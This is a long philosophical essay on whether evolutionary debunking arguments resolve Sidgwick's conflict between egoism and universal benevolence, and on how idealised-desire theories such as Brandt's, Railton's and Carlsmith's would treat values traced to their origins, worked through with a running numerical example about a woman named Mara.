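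In a review with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*, Schultz points out that prudence doesn't by itself amount to egoism. Mara could think that next year's toothache matters as much as today's without thinking that only her own toothaches matter. But Sidgwick also found it as reasonable to aim only at one's own good as to aim at everyone's. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason.

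Suppose Mara has the only tablet, which would spare her 3 units of pain or Ahmed 4. Rational egoism implies that she has reason only to take it herself, while universal benevolence implies that she ought to give it to Ahmed. Sidgwick required self-evident principles to be consistent with one another, so he had to conclude that at least one of these two wasn't self-evident, but he couldn't tell which.

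Sidgwick saw that religion would remove the conflict. If God rewarded and punished people so that benevolence was always ultimately in their interest, Mara would lose nothing overall by giving Ahmed the tablet. Sidgwick had lost his childhood faith, and he devoted much of his life to psychical research in the hope of finding evidence for a more rational religion. According to Hauskeller (2015), he eventually concluded that nobody could make ethics completely rational.

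### De Lazari-Radek and Singer's solution

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) claim to resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They revised the argument in their 2014 book, and Schultz quotes the book's three conditions for an intuition to have the highest possible reliability: careful reflection must lead to a conviction that the intuition is self-evident, other careful thinkers must independently agree, and there must be no plausible explanation of the intuition as the product of a psychological process that does not track the truth.

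Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Egoism and universal benevolence can both seem self-evident after careful reflection.
2. Natural selection would have made our own good seem especially important whether or not it was.
3. Natural selection would not have made a stranger's good seem equally important, because acting on that belief usually lowers a person's fitness.
4. A general ability to reason explains how people could come to see that universal benevolence is true.
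5. So egoism fails the third condition and universal benevolence meets it.
6. So where the two conflict, universal benevolence is the one to trust.

Step 4 raises the question of why selection would have left us able to grasp a truth that is bad for our fitness. They answer that reason may come as a package, so that a mind unable to recognise moral truths would also have lacked the abilities that helped our ancestors survive. Parfit gives an example of a belief that reason might supply even though the belief itself gives no advantage. It is the belief that if an argument is valid and its premises are true, we have a decisive reason to believe its conclusion. Our ancestors would have done just as well by believing the conclusion without also believing that they had a reason to.

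De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that the package may not exist. Evolution tends to proceed piecemeal, and mathematical and deductive reasoning use different parts of the brain, so one might expect moral reasoning to be at least as distinct. They accept that evidence against the package would undermine their argument.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument requires. Suppose that exactly one of the two principles is true, and that Mara starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Selection would have made egoism seem self-evident to her whichever principle is true, so its seeming self-evident doesn't change her probabilities. Suppose universal benevolence would seem self-evident to her with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. If it does seem self-evident, its probability rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.8.

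But perhaps something other than selection, such as her upbringing, would have made benevolence seem self-evident with probability 0.8 even if it were false. The probability that benevolence is true is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4), which is 0.5 again. So it isn't enough that selection can't explain her belief in benevolence, because whatever does explain it must also depend on whether the belief is true.

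### Whether selection explains egoism

Kahane thinks the argument targets the wrong belief, because it's easy to confuse three beliefs Mara might have about her own good. The first is that she has a reason to promote it, which universal benevolence implies, since she is one of the people who count. The second is that she has a reason to put herself and her family ahead of others, which selection plausibly explains. The third is rational egoism, the belief that she has reason to promote *only* her own good, even at her children's expense. Evolutionary theorists have long argued that a rational egoist would have reproduced poorly in our ancestors' small, close communities, even if she tried to conceal her egoism. Selection is therefore more likely to explain why most people reject rational egoism.

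Hooker (2016) makes a related point in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*. Evolutionary explanations have to show why one trait spread in competition with another, and egoism would beat universal benevolence but lose to a readiness to sacrifice oneself for one's descendants. His example is Jack, who is too old to father more children and can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Suppose his mother would gain 10 units, his daughter 4 and Jack 6. According to common-sense morality, he should help his mother. An egoist would help himself, but helping his daughter is most likely to spread his genes.

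Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that egoism isn't the principle we should expect selection to favour, but think it is much closer to that principle than benevolence is. Staying alive usually raises a person's fitness, since she can then have more children or help the ones she has, whereas harming her own interests to help strangers usually lowers it. They had argued in the book that an egoist would do most of what selection favours, especially if she cares about her children and so counts their flourishing as part of her own.

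Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, answers that the question is what our ancestors would have done if they had cared *only* about themselves. He sees no reason to think such people would have put themselves through childbirth and the work of raising children, and he expects that a war of all against all would have wiped them out. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that they were surprised to hear this from a father, that having children had greatly enriched their own lives, and that any normal parent will unhesitatingly make sacrifices for a child. That is true, but normal parents love their children for the children's sake, and Crisp was asking about people without that love.

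The two sides can disagree about which principle is closer to the values selection gave Mara. She gives her child a weight of 0.5 and a stranger a weight of 0.02. She would have to lower these weights by a total of 0.52 to become an egoist, and raise them by a total of 1.48 to become universally benevolent, so egoism is closer by this measure. But an ancestor who gave her own child a weight of 0 would probably have had no grandchildren. One who gave everybody a weight of 1 might have done better, because, as Crisp notes, the people our ancestors could most easily help were usually their own children.

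Egoism might seem true because people start with an evolved sense that their own good is special and generalise from it, whereas its closeness to what selection favours doesn't explain why anyone finds it true. The philosopher Folke Tersman used this generalisation from self-concern against Crisp, who replied that universal benevolence could equally be a generalisation of an evolved concern for others. Singer and de Lazari-Radek object that selection would have limited this concern to kin, partners and a group of perhaps 200 people. But egoism also departs from what selection favours, since it leaves out concern for one's kin. Crisp therefore seems right that generalising from an evolved concern gives neither principle a clear advantage.

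This matters less to Mara than it did to Sidgwick. She isn't a rational egoist, because she cares about her child and a little about strangers. If she holds any belief of this kind, it is that her own good and her child's come first. Kahane agrees that this belief plausibly has an evolutionary basis.

Hooker doubts that selection explains everything people believe about families. Most of us think it better to give a large benefit to an old, infertile relative than a small one to a young, fertile relative. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that universal benevolence has the same implication, so the example supports them. Hooker would need a case in which people still favour the old relative over a stranger who would gain even more. Singer and de Lazari-Radek suspect such an intuition would have another source, since children learn their morality from parents and other elders, who benefit if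 that morality favours them.

### The badness of pain

In his main objection, Kahane grants all the evolutionary claims. Universal benevolence requires Mara to count everyone's good equally, but it leaves open what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this. In 2016 they corrected a sentence in their book that had derived concern for all sentient beings from the principle alone. They now said that if only the autonomous actions of moral agents had value, the principle would not require concern for every sentient being.

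So before Mara can apply it to Ahmed's toothache, she has to believe that his pain is bad for him. Few beliefs have a clearer evolutionary explanation. Street points out that an animal that enjoyed the feeling of its own bones breaking would have left few descendants. We would therefore think pain is bad whether or not it is.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer can't easily accept that selection explains self-preference while denying that it explains beliefs about what is good for oneself. An ancestor who put herself first but believed that hunger and broken bones were good for her would have gained nothing by putting herself first. Selection must have favoured self-preference together with some beliefs about what one's good consists of. Anyone who traces self-preference to selection is therefore assuming that those beliefs came from selection too.

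If Mara gives up both, she can still believe that whatever is good for people counts equally no matter who gets it, but she has no idea what is good for them. Kahane adds that a few unusual views of the good life could survive because selection would not have favoured them, such as the view that it consists of the ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, or of celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who relied on such views might have to maximise contemplation and ignore toothache. Kahane expects Singer to reject this conclusion, but thinks Singer's only plausible ground would be that suffering must be bad, the kind of appeal to intuition he has criticised throughout his career.

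De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this. They wrote that if debunking undermined every theory of well-being, nobody could favor one as the sole survivor, but one of them might still be true. Kahane replies that Mara would still have no reason to accept any of the theories, and that the chance that one is true wouldn't tell her what to do with the tablet.

He then considers three other ways to save the belief that pain is bad, but each can also be used to defend partiality. The first is that reason may confirm the belief independently of selection, but many people would say the same about their belief that they owe more to their own children. The second, used by defenders of third-factor explanations, is to assume that pain is bad and then explain how selection led us to notice it. If that is legitimate, somebody who is sure that her own child comes first may assume that as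 well. The third is to give up the idea of an independent moral truth. There would then be nothing for selection to have missed, so both beliefs would survive. This would also make strict impartiality harder to defend, because on Street's view moral truths depend on people's attitudes, and most people's attitudes are partial.

Another reply appeals to experience. Mara can feel how bad a toothache is, but nothing she feels shows her that she matters more than Ahmed. Kahane doubts that this helps. Mara can tell by introspection that she is in pain and what the pain is like, but de Lazari-Radek and Singer need its badness to be an objective truth about what there is reason to do, and it's unclear how anyone could observe that. Natural selection would also have disposed her to judge the pain bad as she felt it. Still, the reply identifies a real difference. Someone who doubts that a toothache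 gives everybody a reason to act can be sure that the person who has it wants it to stop.

In *Evolution and utilitarianism*, Jaquet (2018) uses a similar idea to answer Kahane. He combines an objective principle that everyone's well-being counts equally with a subjective theory on which a person's well-being depends on her desires. Ahmed's toothache is then bad for him because he wants to be rid of it. This is not a claim about an independent truth that selection could have led us to miss. The belief that Mara's well-being matters more than Ahmed's would still be a claim about objective reasons, and therefore open to debunking.

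Kahane had said that evolution can explain beliefs about the value of satisfying desires nearly as easily as beliefs about pain. Jaquet therefore has to show that a desire theory is subjective enough to escape the argument, and he argues that it is. This seems the best answer to the objection that the argument defeats itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would have to change their view to use it, because their book rejects desire theories in favour of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself.

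### Whether benevolence escapes

Jaquet's answer helps only if nothing debunks universal benevolence itself. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that benevolence is also open to debunking. He draws on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements are emotional responses for which people find reasons afterwards. If the theory applies to universal benevolence, someone who seems to have reasoned her way to it may have felt compassion first and found the reasons later.

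Hooker suggests that belief in a perfectly impartial and benevolent god could also have helped the principle spread, and Cofnas (2020) spends a chapter of his doctoral thesis on a possible debunking explanation. Nobody has shown that any of these is the actual cause. But an intuition fails de Lazari-Radek and Singer's third condition if a debunking explanation is merely *plausible*, and in Mara's calculation such a cause would bring the probability back to 0.5.

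Independent agreement among thinkers in several religious traditions might seem to support altruism, since they would be unlikely to share the same distortion. Crisp objects that an egoist can appeal to agreement too. The Golden Rule seems to imply that caring about oneself is as rational as caring about others, and self-love arguably has an important role in Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thought. He adds that egoism was, if anything, more important than universal benevolence in ancient Western philosophy.

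Andes's more important objection is that debunking is irrelevant to this dispute on de Lazari-Radek and Singer's own view of reason. They are rational intuitionists, who hold that we can grasp self-evident truths by understanding them. Sidgwick had already pointed out that a belief can have a cause and still be self-evident. If understanding a principle is enough to justify it, its history can't undermine that justification. If understanding isn't enough, both principles lose their support. Andes concludes that the argument debunks both principles or neither, and that Sidgwick's dualism still stands.

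Crisp makes a similar point with arithmetic. If he learned that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 because his hunter-gatherer ancestors had to share out food, he would still believe it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that false arithmetic would not have helped those ancestors. Someone who thought 7 + 5 = 11 would have left one person without a meal. But a moral belief can help people survive without being true.

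They are right about the difference, and Andes's claim of irrelevance seems slightly too strong. A person can be wrong about whether a principle is self-evident, as Sidgwick must have been about at least one of his. If she learns that the principle would have seemed obvious to her whether or not it was true, she has good reason to reconsider it. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer also need our general ability to reason to be reliable when it leads to benevolence and unreliable when it leads to egoism, and Sidgwick used that ability with equal care to reach both.

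### Whether both kinds of reason can count

Singer and de Lazari-Radek call their evolutionary argument "persuasive but not decisive", and they also rely on an argument from Parfit. An egoist thinks it irrational to care less about a pain merely because it will come later. If *when* a pain occurs makes no difference to how bad it is, one can ask why it should matter *whose* it is. Parfit came to think that this argument has some force but isn't decisive either. People are separate from one another, and he thought most of us would find it hard to believe that we have no reason to be more concerned about our own well-being.

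Parfit thought that self-interest and the general good both provide reasons, and that one sometimes outweighs the other, a possibility Sidgwick had overlooked. Suppose that after a shipwreck Mara can save either herself, with 30 years to live, or a stranger with 32. Parfit holds that she has a strong self-interested reason to save herself, because all 30 of her years are at stake, and a weak moral reason to save the stranger, because doing so would add only 2 more years of life. He concludes that she has sufficient reason to save herself, even if it is wrong.

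Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the moral reason looks weak only from Mara's standpoint. From an impartial standpoint, the choice is between 30 years and 32, and the stranger has the stronger reason to hope for rescue. They suspect readers agree with Parfit because they are thinking about what would motivate them in the water rather than what they would have most reason to do. But they appeal to the evolutionary argument again to explain why the impartial standpoint is more rational, so the shipwreck case gives that argument no independent support.

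Their book had also claimed that any form of dualism undermines morality, because people could then do wrong without acting against reason. Crisp describes a form that wouldn't, in which benevolence outweighs self-interest except where Mara would have to make a huge sacrifice to give trivial benefits to a great many people who are already much better off than she is. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept the example but ask why, if self-interest counts at all, benevolence should outweigh it so heavily. This is a fair question, and it arises for any weight between 0 and 1 that she might give a stranger.

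### Crisp's change of mind

In 2016 Crisp held that egoism was no more vulnerable to debunking than benevolence. His December 2025 paper, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has the same title as the article he had been criticising. In it he still denies that selection would favour pure egoism, but he now doubts that self-interest is rational.

Crisp compares two choices. In the first, Mara has to commit the same injustice whatever she does, but can produce either more happiness or less. Crisp thinks no reasonable person could deny that she has a reason to produce more. In the second, she must choose between an outcome in which she does better and Ahmed does worse, and the reverse, with everything else equal. Here Crisp is more inclined to think that evolution explains away her sense of having a reason to favour herself. The first choice depends on value and the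 second on identity, which he calls "a less secure basis for rational judgement".

Crisp also imagines visiting two planets, one where people are willing to sacrifice value for no reason, and another where people are entirely unselfish and give no weight to whose good is at stake. He finds the rationality of those who sacrifice value for no reason more open to doubt.

This is a good reason to reject the view that rationality *requires* self-preference, since the unselfish people don't seem to be missing anything. But it doesn't show that self-preference is irrational, because Mara might be just as rational as they are. The principle that Crisp finds undeniable only gives her a reason to produce more happiness, and he allows that other considerations, such as loyalty to her friends, could outweigh it. She could accept it and still reject de Lazari-Radek and Singer's claim that all reasons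 are impartial.

Crisp's other doubt concerns the self. He agrees that an egoist can accept Parfit's account of identity, but he now takes more seriously a Buddhist view that there are only moments of consciousness, with no self that lasts from one to the next. On that view, more well-being would still be better, but it would be hard to say that anything was good *for Mara*, unless she existed only for a moment. Utilitarians would lose something too. Without selves or actions, their theory could still rank events as better or worse, but nobody would have reasons to act on the ranking.

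Crisp doesn't claim to have settled the matter. When philosophers who are equally well placed to judge disagree, he thinks each should suspend judgement. A philosopher's own view will still seem true to her, but she should stop believing that it is true. This applies to Crisp's present leaning against egoism as much as to the dualism he used to defend. He suggests that philosophers pause the debate over which moral theory is right while they study how moral beliefs arise and why people disagree about them.

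### Comparing four beliefs

The table compares beliefs about what matters on the assumption, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer share, that some of them match an independent truth.

| Belief | Proposed origin | Whether the argument undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| My own good has priority | Selection, because ancestors who neglected themselves left few descendants | Probably, though it does much less against the view that *only* my own good matters |
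| My family's good has priority | Kin selection, and perhaps parents who teach a morality that favours them | Probably, unless the belief is self-evident despite its origin, as Crisp allows |
| Everyone's good counts equally | A general ability to reason, or else compassion, religion or upbringing | Not through selection directly, but one of the other causes might undermine it |
| Pain is bad | Selection, because ancestors who did not avoid injury died young | At least as much as priority for oneself, unless its badness depends on the sufferer's own attitude |

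If there is no independent truth of this kind, the argument undermines none of the four. If there is one, a person might stop putting her own child first because natural selection explains that preference. She would then need a reason other than the belief's origin to keep believing that a stranger's pain is bad.

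## Choosing what an idealised person does with a traced value

If there are no independent truths about value, selection cannot have hidden any from Mara. She can still ask what she would want if she were better informed and reasoned better. The answer depends on the details of the idealisation, especially what the idealised Mara does when she learns where a value came from.

Suppose she can have 10 units of welfare herself or give a stranger 100. She currently gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 0.02, so she values the stranger's 100 units at 2 and keeps the 10. She would give only if the weight were above 0.1, so an idealisation has to make her care more than five times as much about strangers before it changes what she does. If the designers decide that her self-preference is a hidden belief that strangers are less real than she is, and they correct that belief, the weight rises to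 1 and she gives.

Her pity for the robot is easier to deal with. If the robot feels nothing, any procedure that corrects her factual beliefs will leave the 0.05 with no welfare to apply to.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, wanted to criticise desires using only facts and logic. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing a desire by having the person picture the relevant information repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt ruled out the influence of other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because any of these could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. Brandt counted a desire as rational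 if it would survive the process or be produced by it, and as irrational otherwise.

A person can use the test without undergoing the process. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, Velleman (1988) recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a job in Los Angeles. Brandt recommends that the professor ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

Suppose a dog bit Mara when she was four and she has disliked all dogs since. Brandt would call her dislike irrational if it faded when she repeatedly pictured how rarely dogs bite. The relevant information can include where a desire came from, and Brandt was especially suspicious of desires that grew out of false beliefs, generalised from untypical examples, came from artificial methods of teaching, or became exaggerated through early deprivation. But a desire with such a history is irrational only if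 it fades when the person dwells on the facts.

Mara's self-concern would probably survive weeks of picturing ancestors who neglected themselves and left no children, since it is hard to see why this would make her own toothache bother her less. If it did survive, her self-concern would be rational in Brandt's sense, and she would keep the 10 units unless the facts about the stranger moved her much more than they do now.

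Brandt accepted the surprising consequence that his definition counts desires as rational if people learned them so firmly in childhood that no information can remove them. Sennett objects that this includes the desire of an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends and still can't stop drinking. He suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that the facts neither weaken nor strengthen. Mara's self-concern seems to belong there. If it survives, the facts may support it, or it may be too deeply fixed for facts to affect.

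Mara's sympathy could be easier to extinguish than her self-concern. In the toy model of hugs, a baby's sympathy fades as she learns that another child's hugs bring her nothing. If real sympathy works the same way, repeatedly picturing that fact might extinguish Mara's, and Brandt would have to call it irrational. If Byrnes is right that sympathy has its own circuit, hers would survive. But Mara has no false belief about Ahmed in either case, so it seems wrong that the rationality of her concern for him should depend on which theory of the brain is correct.

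The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a similar criticism. It describes cognitive psychotherapy as a way of modifying associations formed by childhood conditioning, and accuses Brandt of confusing this with reasoning. On this reading, he offers a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which may be useful but isn't the same as telling rational desires from irrational ones.

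### Railton's fully informed adviser

On Railton's account, Mara's good is what a fully informed version of her would want the actual Mara to want. The distinction between the two matters because full information can change what she would enjoy. The informed Mara knows how every detective story ends, so she has no wish to read one, but she may still want the actual Mara to.

The adviser knows where all of Mara's values came from, but Railton's account doesn't require her to change them for that reason. He also wanted to avoid an account that made a person's good "intolerably alienating" to her. Sobel (2009) defends theories like Railton's in *Subjectivism and Idealization* and points out that avoiding alienation doesn't limit a person's good to what she already wants. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if he tried it has no reason to feel alienated when a friend recommends it.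 But if impartial concern wouldn't appeal to Mara even when she knew everything, Railton would have no grounds for calling it part of her good.

The adviser's recommendation depends on which question the designers ask her, even though she has the same information each time. If they ask only about Mara's own good, she will probably say that Mara should keep the 10 units. Theories of this type usually count only some of a person's informed desires towards her own good, because otherwise she could never knowingly sacrifice it for someone else. If they ask what the adviser wants overall, Mara's concern for the stranger counts too, but if the weights haven't changed, the comparison is 10 with 2, which still favours keeping the units. If they ask what is morally right, and the adviser uses Railton's standard, which counts everyone's interests equally, the comparison is 10 with 100 and Mara should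 give.

### Reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgements about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. In the wide version, she also takes account of background theories, which can include a theory of where her judgements came from.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes someone who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These beliefs are inconsistent, and in Carlsmith's example the person would give up the last one.

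Suppose Mara has the same beliefs, with confidence 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0.7 in the third, and gives up whichever she is least sure of. She gives up the third and keeps favouring herself over strangers. She then learns that selection would have made her care little about distant strangers whether or not they mattered, so she lowers her confidence in the second belief to 0.6. She now gives up the second belief instead of the third, and gives the stranger the 100 units.

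But she may then trace another belief. Suppose she learns that she believes there is no difference between the cases largely because her teachers rewarded her for treating like cases alike. If she lowers her confidence in that belief by 0.2 as well, her confidence falls to 0.5, so she gives up the belief again and keeps the 10 units. Her choice has changed twice, each time because she traced one more belief. If she traced only the beliefs that favoured herself, she would always move towards altruism.

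She must also decide how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition about a case. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that she use whatever standards work in fields where people can check the answers, such as physics. Simplicity may be a virtue in physics because the truth about the physical world is often simple. If there is no truth about value for her principles to match, that reason for preferring simple ones does not apply.

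### Starting again with a better picture

Steven0461's proposal, which Wei Dai quotes in *What if sympathy depends on anthropomorphizing?*, leaves no old judgements to adjust. He considered futures with many people like himself. Some of his preferences referred to his "unique next experience", which such futures may not contain. So he asked himself "as if for the first time" how valuable various numbers of such people would be, given how good their lives were. He was inclined to answer with empathy and population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, and asked whether this was a mistake.

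Under this procedure, Mara drops the weights of 1, 0.5, 0.02 and 0.05, and the same brain produces new ones from a better picture of the world. The result depends on how the designers phrase the question. If they ask her to compare one person gaining 10 units with another gaining 100, she will probably prefer the 100, because the question doesn't say which person is her. If they tell her that she is the one who would gain 10, she may favour herself as before. Her self-concern could soon return because the procedure discards her preferences but keeps the mechanisms that produced them.

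Asking the impersonal question would also remove the special weight Mara gives her child, and few parents would consider this a correction. Steven0461 had a good reason to start again, since his old preferences might refer to something that didn't exist. Mara's self-concern refers to a woman who does exist, at least in ordinary life, so she needs some other reason to discard it.

### Hanson's two extremes

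The economist Robin Hanson asks a more general question in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?* Everyone's values result from genes, culture and many accidents. Most people think some of these influences have led them into error, so they must decide which to accept as part of themselves. Hanson describes two extreme answers.

At one extreme, a person endorses every accident that affected her choices. If Mara gave money to a beggar on a sunny day and walked past another in the rain, she concludes that she values generosity in sunshine. She keeps her weights, and therefore the 10 units. She might even justify her pity for the robot by deciding that she has always valued letting large-eyed objects out of cupboards, whether or not they feel anything. A person who reasons like this can never discover her mistakes, because she can redescribe any of them as an unusual value.

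At the other extreme, she values only success at natural selection. She regards her other values as guesses about how to achieve it, and rejects any guess that won't help her descendants in the long run. Suppose each unit of her own welfare adds 0.001 to the number of great-grandchildren she can expect, because better health lets her help her child for longer. Her 10 units would add 0.01 great-grandchildren. If the stranger's welfare has no effect on her descendants, his 100 units would add none, so she keeps hers. But if he is the only doctor in her child's village, and each unit of his welfare adds 0.0002, his 100 units would add 0.02, so she gives.

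Neither choice depends on how either person feels. If Mara's 10 units were an evening's pleasure that made no difference to her child, she would count them as worthless too. Even if a robot could suffer terribly, she would care only about how that affected her great-grandchildren. Hanson also includes the selection of memes (ideas and habits that people copy from one another), so it isn't clear whether a stranger who copied Mara's habits would count as her descendant.

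Hanson finds the first extreme hard to accept and leans towards the second, because he sees no principled place to stop between them. One of his readers asks him to compare two futures. In one, his descendants have become small, unintelligent rodents, which aliens like and spread across the galaxy. In the other, his descendants are intelligent but few, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are far more successful at natural selection, but the reader expects Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants. If he does, he wants something for his descendants besides that success.

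Another reader sees nothing inconsistent in admitting that one's values are accidents and applying them anyway. This is fair, but Mara can also be more selective, keeping a value unless its history reveals a false belief, an influence she doesn't want, or a purpose of hers that no longer applies. She must still decide which influences she doesn't want, as Hanson could object, but his second extreme also depends on a choice. Selection is only one of the causes of Mara's values, and how it works doesn't imply that she should favour it over the others.

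The table gives the result of each procedure for Mara's choice.

| Procedure | How she uses a value's origin | Her choice | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandt's test | Pictures it repeatedly to see whether the desire fades | Probably keeps 10 | How her brain responds to the facts |
| Railton's adviser | Knows it, but need not act on it | Keeps 10, or gives by his standard for morality | The question the designers ask |
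| Reflective equilibrium | May trust a judgement less | Either | Which judgements she traces |
| Starting again | Ignores it along with the old value | Gives 100 if the question leaves out "me" | The wording of the question |
| Endorsing every accident | Treats it as a reason to keep the value | Keeps 10 | What she has done before |
| Valuing only natural selection | Treats the value as a guess about leaving descendants | Keeps 10, unless giving helps her descendants more | Effects on her descendants |
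| Correcting a hidden belief that strangers are less real | Treats the value as a mistake about the world | Gives 100 | The decision to call it a belief |

### Why a subjectivist should idealise at all

A subjectivist about a person's good holds that things are good for her because she has the right kind of desire for them. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why the right kind should be the desires she would have under ideal conditions rather than the ones she has. He compares idealising to replacing a watch's battery. People do this because they want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a watch with a weak battery would be as accurate as any other. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why those desires would need idealising.

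Subjectivists can answer that actual desires give implausible results. For example, a woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart although they would be miserable together. Enoch thinks idealising only to avoid such results is ad hoc, because the subjectivist would be adjusting her theory to fit answers she accepted on other grounds. Subjectivists might also say that people already try to imagine their options fully before deciding. Enoch replies that people do this because they implicitly believe in independent values and hope to detect them. He concedes that a subjectivist is in a better position if she openly proposes to revise the ordinary idea of value.

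Sobel argues that informed desires are more truly desires for their objects, which he thinks is a reason for idealising that Enoch missed. A person who wants to know which ice cream she likes best should clear her palate between flavours and make sure she can't still taste toothpaste. These precautions help her find out what each flavour is like, so that she prefers the flavour itself and not a mistaken idea of it. They don't assume that one flavour is correct. Similarly, the woman who longs for her sweetheart wants an imagined marriage that differs from the one she would have.

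This seems a good answer, and it explains why an idealised Mara should stop pitying the robot. She wanted to relieve a creature's distress, and letting a machine out of a cupboard doesn't do that. The answer also supports giving her an accurate idea of what 100 units would mean to the stranger.

It explains much less well why she should learn where her values came from. Her ancestors' reproductive success is not part of what it would be like for her to keep the 10 units or for the stranger to receive the 100. She could understand both outcomes fully without knowing anything about evolution. Sobel mentions another reason for idealising, which is that someone is more rational if she forms her desires in light of all the facts, and these would include facts about origins. But he sets this reason aside, partly because some of the best-known theories of this kind don't require full information.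 Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine her options accurately.

So a subjectivist who follows Sobel needs a further reason to tell the idealised Mara about her ancestors. The most plausible one is that Mara cares about what influences her, as she did when she covered the photographs of the scholarship applicants. If she doesn't care, the designers could leave the history out, except where it would reveal a false belief. Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides of this debate have overlooked the different ways idealisation can work within a subjectivist theory. Correcting Mara's picture of her options and examining the sources of her desires seem to be two of these ways. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

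### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith criticises idealising subjectivism, a view he has been inclined to accept. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person because she would have certain attitudes towards it if she went through some process of idealisation. He thinks the view's appeal may come from simple cases. In one of his examples, which is much like Mara's, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot without consciousness. It is easy to see what correcting Alfred's mistake would involve.

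Other cases in his list are harder. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she knew that it came from a wish to impress her friend. Denny wants to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but would give the money to a malaria charity if he vividly imagined the lives it would save. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer, but wishes she didn't. In each case, the designers of the idealisation have to favour some of the person's attitudes over others, and they need a reason for their choice.

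Carlsmith doubts that "full information" would settle such conflicts. If knowing part of the truth can't tell a person what to want for its own sake, it is unclear why knowing all of it would. A being that knew everything relevant would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that compute something he can't explain to the actual Carlsmith. This version might be seeing something precious, or he might have lost touch with everything the actual Carlsmith cares about.

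The order in which a person learns things could matter too. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose that reading it divides Mara's concern for strangers by 10, and that meeting a famine survivor adds 0.2. If she meets the survivor first, her weight on strangers rises from 0.02 to 0.22 and then falls to 0.022. She compares 10 with 2.2 and keeps. If she reads the novel first, the weight falls to 0.002 and then rises to 0.202. She compares 10 with 20.2 and gives. She has the same two experiences either way, so a procedure that specifies only what she knows at the end doesn't determine what she does.

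The designers might leave the novel out because they think it manipulates people. One test for manipulation is whether the same method could have convinced her of anything. But people also become attached to whichever town and family they grow up in, and most of them don't regard that as brainwashing. The novel might also pass the test, if it works only because of what it says.

Another possibility is to let Mara choose the procedure. If the actual Mara chooses, her ideas about how to reflect can't be criticised, though all her other attitudes can. She may also be undecided between procedures, or choose one that keeps her ignorant forever. If the idealised Mara chooses, the designers need to know which idealised Mara to ask. The Mara who became an egoist will recommend the novel, and the Mara who became an altruist will recommend meeting the survivor. As Carlsmith puts it, "Self-ratification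 is too cheap." Even someone brainwashed into making paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing.

Carlsmith's remaining worry is about passivity. Suppose Mara always tries to do what she would do if she were fully informed, and one day she becomes fully informed. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever a fully informed Mara would do. That doesn't help her, because she is now the fully informed Mara and still has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that at some point a person has to choose for herself instead of trying to predict a choice. He describes a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to refuse to follow that self.

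### How much indeterminacy matters

Carlsmith considers two replies to the objection about indeterminacy. The first is that different procedures may converge, so that it doesn't matter which novel a person reads first, but nobody knows whether they would. The second is that some disagreement is tolerable, just as people can be bald although nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Hardly any of Carlsmith's possible selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and if nearly all of them reject something, he has a good reason to reject it now.

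Mara can work out where her possible selves agree. Suppose they give a stranger's welfare weights from 0.02 to 1, and she has 10 units at stake. All of them would keep the units if the stranger would gain fewer than 10, and all of them, including the one with her present weights, would give the units up if he would gain more than 500. They disagree about gains between 10 and 500, which include the offer of 100. The egoist and the person who values only natural selection would not agree to give even above 500, but Mara has little reason to listen to them unless she already shares some of their outlook.

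One of Carlsmith's readers suggests idealising in small steps, with the person approving each step before taking the next. Mara might begin by getting some sleep, checking her facts and talking to the stranger. This is a sensible way to avoid becoming unrecognisable, and it gives her actual values more influence over where she ends up. But the reader admits that even simple steps involve value judgements, because a person with conflicting desires can strengthen some and weaken others.

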